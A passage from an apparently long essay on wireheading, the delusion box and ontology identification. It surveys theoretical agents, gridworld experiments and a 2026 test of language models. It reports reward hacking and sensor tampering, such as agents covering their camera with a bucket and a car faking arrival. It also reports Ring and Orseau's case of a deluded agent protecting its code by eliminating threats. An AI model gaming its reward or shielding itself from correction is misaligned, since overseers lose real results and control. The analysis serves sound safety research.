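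In the same interview, Orseau admitted that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In a deterministic world, any surprising observation rules out some hypotheses about how the world works. In a world with real randomness, static on a detuned television is always surprising and teaches the agent nothing, but the agent may watch it forever. Orseau conceded that this could be called self-delusion. The agent can do it without a delusion box, by pointing its camera at the television.

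*AIXIjs* (2017), a browser-based demonstration of AIXI-like agents, shows this happening. Its "Hooked on noise" experiment puts a source of random percepts next to the agent's start on a small grid. Two agents that seek improbable observations stayed beside it and stopped exploring. A third, which values only changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the first kind of agent entropy-seeking and the second information-seeking. Curiosity rewards in ordinary machine learning have a similar weakness. *Satisfied, Not Solving* recounts how Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" and a button to change the channel. The TV slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned the task.

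A knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box because it doesn't have the kind of goal its designers wanted to give it. In another *AIXIjs* experiment, an agent of this kind searched a grid for a reward dispenser. One version was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, so once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. It visited 77% of the grid on average. A version with separate beliefs about every tile kept exploring and visited almost 99%. Neither version valued the reward it found. Similarly, a knowledge-seeking diamond machine would study diamonds until it could predict them, then have no further use for them.

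### Where nothing needs redirecting

The other three agents never had a goal about diamonds either. Their utility functions take percepts as input, both before and after the agent learns about the box. Learning about the box changes P(DB), a belief about the world. When P(DB) passes the threshold, the agent's behaviour flips, but its utility function does not change. Ring and Orseau accept this, writing that from the agent's perspective "it is just doing its job".

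In the terms of the introduction, this is tampering and not redirection, because the machine only uses its better model to find an easier way to reach a goal it already had. The two could look the same from outside. In either case, a machine might dig up diamonds for months, acquire a better model, and then tape a photograph to its camera.

The result is relevant here because it describes what happens after a goal is redirected. Once the diamond machine decides that D means a pixel pattern, it has an observation-based utility function, and the goal-seeker's threshold applies to it. By then it has a good model of its camera, so P(DB) is probably close to 1. An agent that starts with an observation-based goal can reach the same point without an ontological crisis.

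More careful reasoning doesn't protect the agent. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement, would still use the box. The proof would be valid because the box increases utility as the program defines it. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about whether to enter a machine that gives you the most pleasant delusions but makes you useless to the real world. They think a reinforcement-learning agent would enter, but an agent with a utility function over world states would not.

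### What a deluded agent still cares about

Ring and Orseau's second model suggests that an agent that uses the box is not harmless, even though it has lost interest in the outside world. In this model, the inner environment can read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step until the simpleton replaces its original code, after which it receives no reward.

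In this special case, the reinforcement-learning agent's reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. Ring and Orseau define a "survival agent" whose only aim is to keep its original code. The two agents have the same utility here, so their optimal versions behave identically. The reinforcement-learning agent is well placed to survive because it has falsified only its reward and can still watch for threats.

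A prediction-seeking agent also needs to keep its code, but this is harder because it can't see danger coming while it uses the box, and each look at the real world risks a wrong prediction. A goal-seeking agent might first find somewhere safe and then use the box for as long as it needs. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating, or eliminating threats. A redirected diamond machine that values the pixel pattern at every step would be in the same position as the prediction-seeking agent. It would have a strong interest in keeping the photograph in place, but the photograph would block its view of anyone who came to remove it.

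### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the delusion box into a small program for testing standard learning algorithms. The agent walks around a grid of tomato plants and waters a plant by stepping on its tile. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent. One tile contains a bucket. When the agent stands on it, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

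Watering the plants earns less reward than using the bucket, because other plants dry out while the agent tends one, whereas the bucket gives the maximum reward at every step. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. Both algorithms learned to collect high rewards using the bucket and scored poorly on actual watering.

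Leike and colleagues object to their own test by asking how the agent should know that the cell contains a bucket and not a sprinkler that waters the whole garden. The reward is the same either way while the agent stands there. The agent can tell them apart by leaving the cell, because a sprinkler would leave the plants wet and the bucket doesn't. But an agent rewarded for how the plants look has no reason to act on the difference. A2C and Rainbow don't build a world model, so the experiment demonstrates the failure of an observation-based goal but can't show whether a model change would cause such a failure.

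*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on a text version of the task, without training them on it or telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 out of a possible 55 or so on apparent watering, and 3.4 out of about 15 on real watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, so it seems not to have used the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao read the gaps between apparent and real watering as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But a model that stayed in the bucket's cell would have scored far more than 13 on apparent watering, and a model that doesn't know the task could also wander into that cell. In another of their tasks, a model earned a high safety score by accident because it mistook a shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

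The box and the bucket both give reward indefinitely, so a cap on the total might help. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents refilled a satiation signal instead of doing their task, even though the signal's total was capped at 0.75 per episode. With that cap, the optimal agent presses the refill button only once or twice. On a task that involved finding a key and unlocking a door, the trained agents succeeded in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. Their policies with the button stayed close to random, so they hadn't found a clever plan. Ring and Orseau's argument is about agents that use the box because doing so is optimal. A cap can fix that incentive, but a trained agent may still refill the signal instead of doing its task.

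### AIXI with other beliefs and other goals

Later theory has changed two parts of the AIXI model that Ring and Orseau used: the agent's picture of itself and its utility function.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside it. AIXI can still understand a delusion box, because its sensors can be part of the game even if its mind isn't. They also study "joint AIXI", a variant that uses a single distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts, as products of the same laws. They show that joint AIXI can struggle with a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the agent's last action, either 0 or 1.

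That environment is, in effect, a delusion box with only two programs, "output 0" and "output 1". For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain that the copy will match. It might then undervalue the box, but only because it predicts the box badly. An adversary picks these sequences in the proof, and nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would produce one. With a rescaled version of its beliefs, the agent does learn every deterministic environment.

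Other variants predict better. Reflective AIXI can consider environments that contain agents like itself, and Self-AIXI is also uncertain about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective AIXI's mathematical tool, an idealised "reflective oracle", to agents that learn about one another. Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI still maximise reward and value a fake reward of 1 as much as a real one, so making an agent aware that it is part of the world doesn't keep it out of the delusion box.

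In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough opening stretch of a history nearly determines its value. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In one of their examples, the agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t if the agent claims it at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal. The goal "a diamond appears eventually" isn't continuous either, since a diamond could still appear after any number of days without one.

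They also reconsider how an agent should interpret hypotheses that stop making predictions after some point. One interpretation treats the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent gets no reward. Another treats it as complete ignorance about what comes next, so a cautious agent assumes the worst. The choice of interpretation can change which action the agent prefers. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but each time has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The safe action is worth 1. The risky action is worth 2/3 under the death interpretation, but 4/3 under the ignorance interpretation if 1 is the lowest possible reward, because even the worst future then gives 1 per step. When the lowest possible reward is 0, as in Ring and Orseau's model,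 the two interpretations agree, so Ring and Orseau's survival argument still holds.

The wider choice of utility functions matters more, because a history includes the agent's actions. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker looks only at observations, so it can't distinguish an image it dug for from one it programmed, whereas a utility function over whole histories can. The simplest version scores 1 for a diamond image only if the agent has never taped anything over its camera. In the introduction's example, digging then scores 0.6 and taping scores 0. This works only if the designer has listed every deluding action, and the machine could still hire someone else to do the taping.

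A better version scores each history by the probability, according to the agent's own beliefs, that a diamond is on the table. If the history includes taping up a photograph, a diamond image is no evidence of a diamond, because the agent expected to see that image anyway. Averaged over everything the agent might see, an action's score is the probability that it leads to a diamond, which is 0.6 for digging and 0 for taping. A sum of these scores over time, with weights that shrink fast enough, is a continuous function, so Wyeth and Hutter's theorem covers it.

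An AIXI-like agent therefore doesn't have to use the box, even though its only information is its actions and percepts. But it needs a way to calculate the probability of a diamond, which again raises the introduction's problem of finding diamonds inside arbitrary programs.

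## Hibbard's agent: defining utility on a learned model

A designer can avoid searching arbitrary programs for diamonds by having the agent learn a simpler kind of model, made of separate variables. Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* as a remedy for the delusion box. He started from his own motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were, not about what he could see. Films don't interfere with this, because he knows they are make-believe and doesn't use them to update his picture of the real world.

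An agent of this kind works out its utility in two steps. It begins by looking for the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, which is the model with the highest value of

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|).

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions. |q| is the length of the model in bits, so the other factor favours short models. For example, a model that always outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A model one bit longer would replace it only if it gave the same observations a probability above 0.256.

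The agent then estimates what was going on inside the model. If z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z), summed over all z.

For the diamond machine, this could be the score from the end of the previous section, which is the probability that a diamond is on the table, given everything the machine has done and seen.

The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned any model, so the goal starts out as a specification. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", perhaps with an address and some photographs to help the agent find him. The agent spends a training period learning about its environment, then matches the specification to some structure in the model and starts to pursue the goal. Hibbard doesn't explain how the matching works. He assumes the utility function comes with algorithms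 that do it.

### Why the agent keeps looking

Hibbard's first example has three hidden true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it is flipped. The agent has two sensor readings, o and p, which show s and v respectively, but it never sees r. It can also switch on an override, b, a small delusion box that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses.

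The agent can discover from its readings that something outside its sensors affects them. Apart from the occasional 1% flip, the readings usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false readings have only four combinations, so they alone can't determine the position in a seven-step cycle. And if the agent overrides the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the override, so something outside the sensors must store the position. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of short rules and starting values. Only the true rule reproduced the cycle, and he concludes that an agent with enough data is very likely to learn the true model.

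The agent's goal is to make its action a equal "the environment variable that is not observed" in o or p. In the learned model, that variable is r, so the agent has to match r at every step. If it keeps its sensors clear, it always succeeds, because r is the previous value of s, which the agent has just seen. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the success rate as 0.99, but the equations make it exactly 1.) If the agent overrides its sensors for one step, it has to work out s from older readings, and its chance of matching r at the next step falls to 99%. After 100 steps of override, the chance is about 66%, and it keeps falling towards 50%. Hibbard proves that the agent will therefore leave the override off.

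This reason exists only because of the 1% flips. If s always followed its rule, the agent could learn the cycle, note its place in it, and go on winning with its sensors covered. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model places no extra value on continued observation, so it would have no reason either to delude itself or to avoid doing so. He replies in his book that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly. That may be true, but the benefit of looking can still be tiny. If s flipped once in a million steps, one step of looking would improve the next bet by one part in a million, and the agent would do better to turn the sensor off if running it reduced expected utility by more than that.

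Hibbard's general explanation for why such agents won't delude themselves is that they need more precise estimates of the model's variables to get more utility. This is true of a bet, where the agent has to match a hidden value, but not of every goal. If the diamond machine is 60% sure that a diamond is on the table, looking will raise its estimate to 1 with probability 0.6 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.6. Looking increases expected utility only if the machine can do something about a bare table, such as digging again, so a machine that has finished its work has no reason to keep its webcam clear.

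### One phrase, two variables

In Hibbard's second example, the goal concerns something the agent does observe. A hidden clock redraws a hidden variable, s, by a fair coin flip every fourth step, and s stays the same in between. The agent's sensor reading, o, shows s unless the agent switches on the override b, in which case o shows c, a value the agent picks. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action a equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

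Hibbard takes that phrase to refer to s. The agent sees the current value of s and bets on the next one. On three steps out of four, s doesn't change and the agent wins. On the fourth, it wins half of the time. Its average is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If it leaves the override on permanently, it learns nothing about s and wins half of its bets, for an average of 0.5. So it chooses to look. (In the order of moves that Hibbard sets out at the start of his paper, the agent has to act before it sees that step's reading. Honest betting would then earn 0.75, which still beats 0.5.)

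He stops there, but the phrase could also fit another variable in the model, the reading o, which the agent observes most directly. If the phrase refers to o, the agent wins whenever the reading equals its previous bet, and the agent controls the reading. It bets "true", switches on the override b and sets c to "true". Since o equals c whenever b is on, it wins every time.

| What the phrase refers to | Average when the agent looks honestly | Average when it always overrides |
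|---|---|---|
| the external variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| the sensor reading o | 0.875 | 1 |

Once an agent with the second goal had missed a coin flip, it would never look again, because an unaltered reading has only an even chance of matching its bet, while the override always matches.

The two agents share an environment, an accurate model, a two-step formula and an identically worded instruction from their designer. Whether an agent deludes itself depends only on which variable the phrase in that instruction refers to, and Hibbard assumes which variable that is.

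The case for s is reasonable, because the phrase mentions an *environment* variable and Hibbard counts sensor readings as part of the agent. His first example has a similar safeguard, because a variable that doesn't appear in o or p can't be o or p. But this requires a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. In a toy model, the designer draws that boundary by labelling the variables, but the diamond machine's lens and cable are physical objects in the room, just like the table. Ruling out the final pixel values would still leave the image on the sensor chip, which is also something in the environment that the machine observes.

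The agent's experience doesn't settle the question either. While the override is off, o and s agree at every step, so a model could use a single variable for both, and the phrase could refer only to that variable. When the agent tries the override and finds that the reading can differ from whatever lies behind it, the variable splits into two, and the agent has a small ontological crisis. The training period helps because the agent experiments before it matches the goal to the model. But Hibbard expects real-world agents to keep learning after training, and he accepts that the match between goal and model may then change.

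*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) addresses the worry that the agent's model will be inaccurate. Hibbard replies that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair answer to the worry about accuracy, but the agent that overrides its reading forever has a model that describes exactly how s, o and the override work.

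### A goal about states can still favour delusion

Everitt and Hutter generalize Hibbard's argument in an appendix to their work on learning goals from rewards. They describe a state as a pair (x, d). The inner state x covers everything outside the delusion, such as the position on a chessboard. The delusion d is a function applied to the incoming signal. It is the identity function when the agent's sensors are accurate. They call a utility function "inner state based" if changing d never changes the utility.

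Their Theorem 22 shows that the value of an action a is then

Σ B(x | a) u(x), summed over the inner states x,

where B(x | a) is the probability that the agent assigns to reaching x. The proof takes three lines. For each x, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the states that share that x and differ only in d. Since they all have the same utility, d drops out of the sum. If the diamond machine digs, it scores 0.6, and if it digs and also tapes up the photograph, it still scores 0.6. The photograph doesn't help, so the machine has no incentive to use it.

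Deluding itself doesn't hurt Everitt and Hutter's agent either, because the agent acts only once and never needs its sensors for a later decision. Their theorem removes the incentive for self-delusion. Hibbard's examples add an incentive to keep observing, which requires a series of decisions in a changing world.

Their Example 23 shows that the condition on u is necessary. Let u′(x) be the reward that an honest sensor would report, and define the agent's utility as

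u(x, d) = d(u′(x)).

This is a function of the state, because d is part of the state. But if d turns every signal into 1, the utility is 1 whatever x is, so the agent prefers that delusion. Defining utility over states therefore does not necessarily prevent wireheading. The sensor reading in Hibbard's second example works the same way, since o is s after the override has acted on it. Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard told them privately that his functions differed in spirit from inner-state-based ones, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

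A goal may also depend only slightly on whether the agent's sensors are deluded. If the utility of the same inner state never differs by more than ε between honest and deluded sensors, the agent can gain at most ε by deluding itself. With ε = 0.05, a diamond machine that could get an expected utility of 0.6 by digging honestly would prefer a deluding plan only if that plan still had at least a 0.55 probability of producing a diamond.

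Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest a way to build such goals. The agent represents the world as a long string of bits, applies one scoring rule to every short stretch of the string, and adds up the results. A delusion that changes only a small part of the string has little effect on the total. The method assumes that the string is laid out roughly like the world and the designer cares about all parts of the world about equally. It doesn't suit a goal about one diamond on one table, because a diamond-like pattern in the stretch that describes the camera could add as much to the total as the diamond.

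Anyone using these results has to know which parts of the agent's state belong to x and which to d. Everitt and Hutter say that a designer could write a suitable goal for chess *if* the designer could read the board position from the agent's internal state. If the agent replaces its model, somebody has to identify those parts again in the new one.

### Why not just edit the model?

Hibbard points out that the r in his agent's utility function is a variable in the agent's model, not the actual variable in the environment. This suggests that the diamond machine could satisfy its utility function more easily by finding the place in its memory that records whether there's a diamond on the table and setting it to "yes".

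The machine gains nothing from editing its memory if it evaluates plans with its current model. It predicts that after the edit the table will be bare and the machine will be wrong about it, and a bare table scores 0. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that an agent that chooses plans by its current beliefs about future states has no incentive to give its future self false beliefs. An agent that chose plans by what it would believe afterwards would have an incentive to edit its memory. They also mention the more ordinary problem that agents trained on a learned model often find plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

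Hibbard suggests that an agent's model should include the agent's own hardware, so that the agent can judge whether an upgrade is worthwhile. The diamond machine's model would then contain both the gem and a physical memory cell that has always read "yes" when the gem was there. The predicted result of the edit scores 0 if D refers to the gem, but 1 if D refers to the cell, because the cell will read "yes" after the edit. In the second case, the goal has been redirected onto an internal representation. Evaluating plans with the current model doesn't prevent this, because the model's prediction about the cell is correct.

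Hibbard also considers whether an agent would rewrite its own utility function so that it could enjoy deluding itself. He describes a self-modifying agent as a policy that takes the history so far and returns two things: an action, and the policy to use from then on. His Proposition 4 states that the agent always has a best choice that keeps its present policy. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent discounts the future by a constant factor at each step.
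- The environment can't read or write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, then at some later point that policy would have to choose an action and a successor that the agent rates above its own choice. But the agent's policy is defined to pick the highest-rated pair, so no other policy can be better. The agent bases all its ratings on its present utility function, so it doesn't rate a new function higher for being easier to satisfy.

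*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. Self-modification is safe for an agent that judges possible futures by its current utility function. It is dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which evaluates each future with the utility function it would have in that future. An "ignorant" agent, which doesn't consider how a modification would affect its later behaviour, may modify itself out of indifference.

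Proposition 4 helps less with redirection than it seems to because, as Hibbard notes, it isn't specific to model-based utility functions. A reward maximiser would also keep its goal, and would use the delusion box to pursue it. An agent whose goal already refers to o or to a memory cell would protect that goal just as reliably as one whose goal refers to the gem.

The proposition also doesn't cover learning. An agent can't use its current model to predict whether another model would be more accurate, so Hibbard has it choose models by looking back at its history. The model can therefore change without the agent comparing policies, and what the goal refers to may change with it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the utility function two inputs, the history from which the agent learned its model and the possible future history being evaluated with that model. A delusion that the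 agent plans for later then can't alter the model used to evaluate the plan. But once the agent learns from a longer history, the goal has to be matched to the model again.

### Hacking motives and hacking representations

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish two ways an agent might deliberately make its goals easier to reach. It can edit the system that assigns value ("motivation hacking"), or change the representations in its world model so that they lead to more predictions of value ("representation hacking"). Their example is an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them, which is easier than maintaining a habitat for real ones.

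Herd and colleagues accept that, in principle, an agent with a fixed goal that evaluates actions by their predicted results would not hack its motivation. They are less sure that anyone could build a competitive agent this way, because predicting the state of the world for every possible action and line of thought takes a great deal of computation. People seem to do it for only some of their decisions and otherwise rely on learned associations with reward. Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid that uses such shortcuts to direct its thoughts but makes full predictions before it acts, especially when the action would edit its own motives.

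They argue that even a full prediction doesn't prevent representation hacking, so the designer must also define the goal in a way that a simulation can't fulfil. The bunny agent, for example, knows that the simulated bunnies are software if it has a good model. It will value them only if its concept of a bunny includes software bunnies, and in that case it isn't acting on a false belief. The example raises the same question as Hibbard's phrase about what the goal refers to.

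Herd and colleagues also see a trade-off involving "representation drift", their term for goal change that comes from ordinary learning. They suggest that human motives cope with this drift fairly well because value spreads by association. A Christian who loses their faith often still wants to help the poor, since helping has become rewarding in its own right. A hard-wired goal has no such support when the agent's concepts change. But association also spreads value from real things to simulations that resemble them. The diamond machine has seen the pixel pattern with every diamond, so if it valued things by association, it would probably value the pattern long before it changed its model.

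### Tampering with what a reward function sees

Everitt and colleagues bring Hibbard's idea closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program called the reward function computes the reward from some input. An agent might interfere with the input without changing the program. Their examples include a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

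Tampering is hard to define. Turning the camera changes the input, but an agent has to turn its camera to do its job. Holding a picture in front of the lens seems like tampering, yet the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering as changing the relationship between the input and the features of the world that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. To apply this definition, one must already know that the task is about gems and not images.

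The agent's incentive to tamper depends partly on whether it shares sensors with the reward function. Blocking a shared camera also deprives the agent of information it may need. With separate cameras, the agent can corrupt the reward function's input without losing its own view, so it has more incentive to tamper.

One solution is to define the reward function over the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, such a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, moves right and then stops, which is the best way to collect the real diamond. This works, but a designer who knows the right actions in advance could simply program them.

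The other solution is Hibbard's, which Everitt and colleagues call belief-based rewards. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, the internal summary of its history that it also uses to plan. The agent still needs observations to keep its beliefs accurate, but it gets no reward for a diamond it believes is fake.

That requires the reward function to interpret the belief state correctly. If it doesn't, the agent can exploit the error by reaching a belief state that the function misinterprets. In the diamond grid, the reward must depend on the agent's beliefs about real diamonds, not its beliefs about fake images of them. An accurate belief state may well contain both, just as Hibbard's model contains both s and o.

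The belief state also has to keep track of the diamonds. A model that learns only to predict future observations need not represent anything that those observations could never reveal. In the grid, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake, so remembering where the real diamonds are improves its predictions. If a photograph were permanently stuck to the diamond machine's only webcam, and the machine had no other evidence about the table, its model could stop representing the gem without predicting any worse. D could then refer only to the photograph and what it causes inside the machine.

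Some learned models may be close to this already. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), such models often work with a compressed code, z = enc(o), which an encoder computes from the observation, instead of predicting raw observations. A utility function defined on z is observation-based rather than model-based if z depends only on the current image, because a perfect photograph of a diamond then gives the same z as a diamond. To tell the two apart, the agent has to combine the image with its memory of what it did. Hibbard similarly notes that if his agent's actions played no role in its utility, it couldn't take into account that some of them block its view.

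A belief-based reward function may also encourage different behaviour after the agent's model changes, as in the introduction's example of the swapped number pairs. An agent that takes its own future behaviour into account when planning may try to keep its present model, even if a more accurate one is available, so that it goes on pursuing the same goal. It could also accept the new model if the reward function changed to match, but somebody would have to supply the translation, which is the problem de Blanc tried to solve. An agent that plans as though it will always use its present model has no incentive to interfere with the update. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the agent won't tamper with its beliefs, but the agent also has no incentive to check whether its goal will still refer to diamonds afterwards.

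## The diamond maximizer: finding a valued object inside a changing model

Hibbard assumed that a utility function would come with algorithms for finding its object, whether John Smith or a diamond, in whatever model the agent learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made finding the object a research problem. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes several attempts, none of which works.

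The task leaves out most of what usually makes AI difficult. The program has unlimited computing power, and the outside world can affect it only through its official inputs. It never meets another agent like itself, and it doesn't have to reason about its own workings. Diamond also has a short definition, unlike happiness or fairness. The remaining problem is how to attach a goal to something outside the agent. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can't do this for diamond probably can't do it for more complicated values either.

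A designer who writes the goal by hand doesn't know what diamonds are ultimately made of or how the agent represents them. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something physicists haven't found yet. Even a designer who knew all of physics wouldn't know which ones and zeros in the agent's memory stand for carbon. The designer could show the agent graphite and a diamond and watch which parts of its memory respond, but this would help only until the agent reorganised its memory to compute faster.

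### A goal about pictures

The first attempt starts from AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI that considers every program that is shorter than *l* bits and runs in less than time *t*. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predicted percepts. A program that has predicted the webcam stream perfectly for a year presumably contains some description of the table and the gem, but the designer has no general way to find that description.

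In an extreme example from Yudkowsky, a program might predict the agent's percepts well because it simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and then gives that civilization a reason to predict them. To count the diamonds in the room, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, read its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond, if it had one. Even then, it could get the count only if the civilization had already counted the diamonds.

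The designer can read only a program's predicted percepts, so the closest goal they can give the agent is to see pictures of diamonds. Yudkowsky expects an agent with this goal to build a second machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

This ends like the delusion box, but the agent didn't reinterpret anything. The designer wanted diamonds and settled for pictures because they could identify nothing else in the model. But an agent that had to rebind its own goal inside a model it couldn't read would face the designer's problem, and it might settle on its percepts for the same reason, even with no preference for easy goals.

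### An agent that can think only in atoms

A designer could avoid unreadable hypotheses by allowing only readable ones. Yudkowsky imagines a designer who knows about atoms but not nuclei and builds "AIXI-atomic", an agent that considers only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. A fixed rule converts simulated light hitting the simulated webcam into predicted pixels, so the agent can compare its hypotheses with what it sees.

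In a universe made of classical atoms, this would be a goal about diamonds. The agent would gain nothing by taping up a photograph, because the count would stay the same.

Our universe isn't made of classical atoms, and the agent eventually sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. Nuclear physics isn't among its hypotheses, but it can still explain the results by supposing that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates a quantum universe and sends the output to the agent's webcam. This is probably the simplest explanation the designer has left available. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the outer world where it thinks the computer is, though Yudkowsky doesn't think it's obvious what the agent would actually do.

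Adding nuclear hypotheses wouldn't be enough to fix this. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that the world is nuclear, but its utility function finds no type-6 objects there and returns 0. The value of an action is then

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (diamond atoms in the outer atomic world).

The first term is 0 whatever the agent does, so only the one-in-a-million possibility affects its choice. The agent would rather add an average of one diamond atom outside the supposed computer than turn a real mountain into diamond. According to Arbital, an agent that gives nuclear universes no probability behaves identically to one that gives them all the same utility.

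### Too near and too far

Neither agent ever has an ontological crisis. AIXI-atomic's goal is as stable as a goal about percepts, because the set of atomic universes it considers never changes. But both agents have the wrong goal. AIXI's is about its own percepts, which are real but are not the world outside it, and AIXI-atomic's is about a kind of universe that doesn't exist.

The corridor agent couldn't tell a simulated corridor from the real one. AIXI-atomic makes the opposite mistake and takes a real diamond for a simulated one. It would reject both the gem and the photograph because neither contains fundamental carbon. A good rebinding rule therefore has to allow for different accounts of what diamonds are made of, but still require them to be in the right place in the causal chain.

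These may be separate problems. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems of differing difficulty, a large group of which concern granularity. Discovering nuclei is a change of granularity, because the model keeps the diamond and adds detail inside it. When the diamond machine discovers its camera, the model instead gains new objects alongside the diamond. The introduction's default rule, which transfers value from a thing to whatever it consists of, suits the discovery of nuclei. It helps with the camera only if D has already been identified as the gem.

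Neither kind of change requires new physics. A realistic agent would use a "multi-level map", thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. Yudkowsky expects such an agent to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds out what they are really made of. Arbital's article lists no formal theory for reasoning with probabilities over such maps, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

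### The cause of pictures of diamonds

A more promising repair is to use a language that can explain any computable stream of percepts, but in which every explanation is a causal model. This keeps the hypotheses readable without fixing the physics in advance. Arbital's example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which at the next step. Hibbard's toy environments were small models of this kind. A designer could follow the arrows back from the pixels and define diamonds as "the causes of pictures of diamonds".

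This definition avoids both failures. It doesn't mention atoms, so it still works after the agent discovers nuclei. The pictures have the same cause as before, and the agent just knows more about it. And since a picture doesn't cause itself, the goal is no longer about pixels.

But every picture has a long line of causes:

eruption that brought the diamond to the surface → diamond → person who put it on the table → reflected light → lens → charge on the sensor chip → pixels

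Moving the goal from the percept to its cause rules out only the pixels, the last link in the causal chain, so every earlier link still qualifies. An agent that chose the eruption might look for volcanoes. One that chose the charge on the chip could shine a suitable pattern of light at it, which would effectively be wireheading.

The definition also depends on when the agent applies it. Once the machine tapes up a photograph, the photograph also causes diamond pictures, so the goal has to refer to whatever caused the *original* pictures. Arbital's research agenda includes showing that an agent would treat the boundaries of what it values as a historical fact that its later actions can't change. That would stop the machine from making photographs count by using them, but it wouldn't determine which of the original causes counts.

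A description could narrow the choice. The designer would search the model for, say, "things that are bound to four similar things", and repeat the search whenever the model changed. Light doesn't fit that description, and neither does a pattern of charge. Unfortunately silicon does, because a silicon crystal has the same structure as diamond, and the webcam's sensor is a piece of crystalline silicon. It even helps to cause the pictures. (The chip is there whether or not the picture shows a diamond, so the designer could exclude it by asking for a cause that comes and goes with the diamond pictures.)

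Arbital also gives a tighter description, in which each bound thing contains six smaller things of each of three kinds. This picks out carbon-12, which has six electrons, six protons and six neutrons. It excludes silicon, but a designer who didn't know about nuclei couldn't have written it, and it also excludes carbon-14. Yudkowsky compares the carbon-14 question to whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Once people learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to value a creature that has only some of them, and they can't settle that by studying physics or anatomy.

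### Getting the agent to pick the right link

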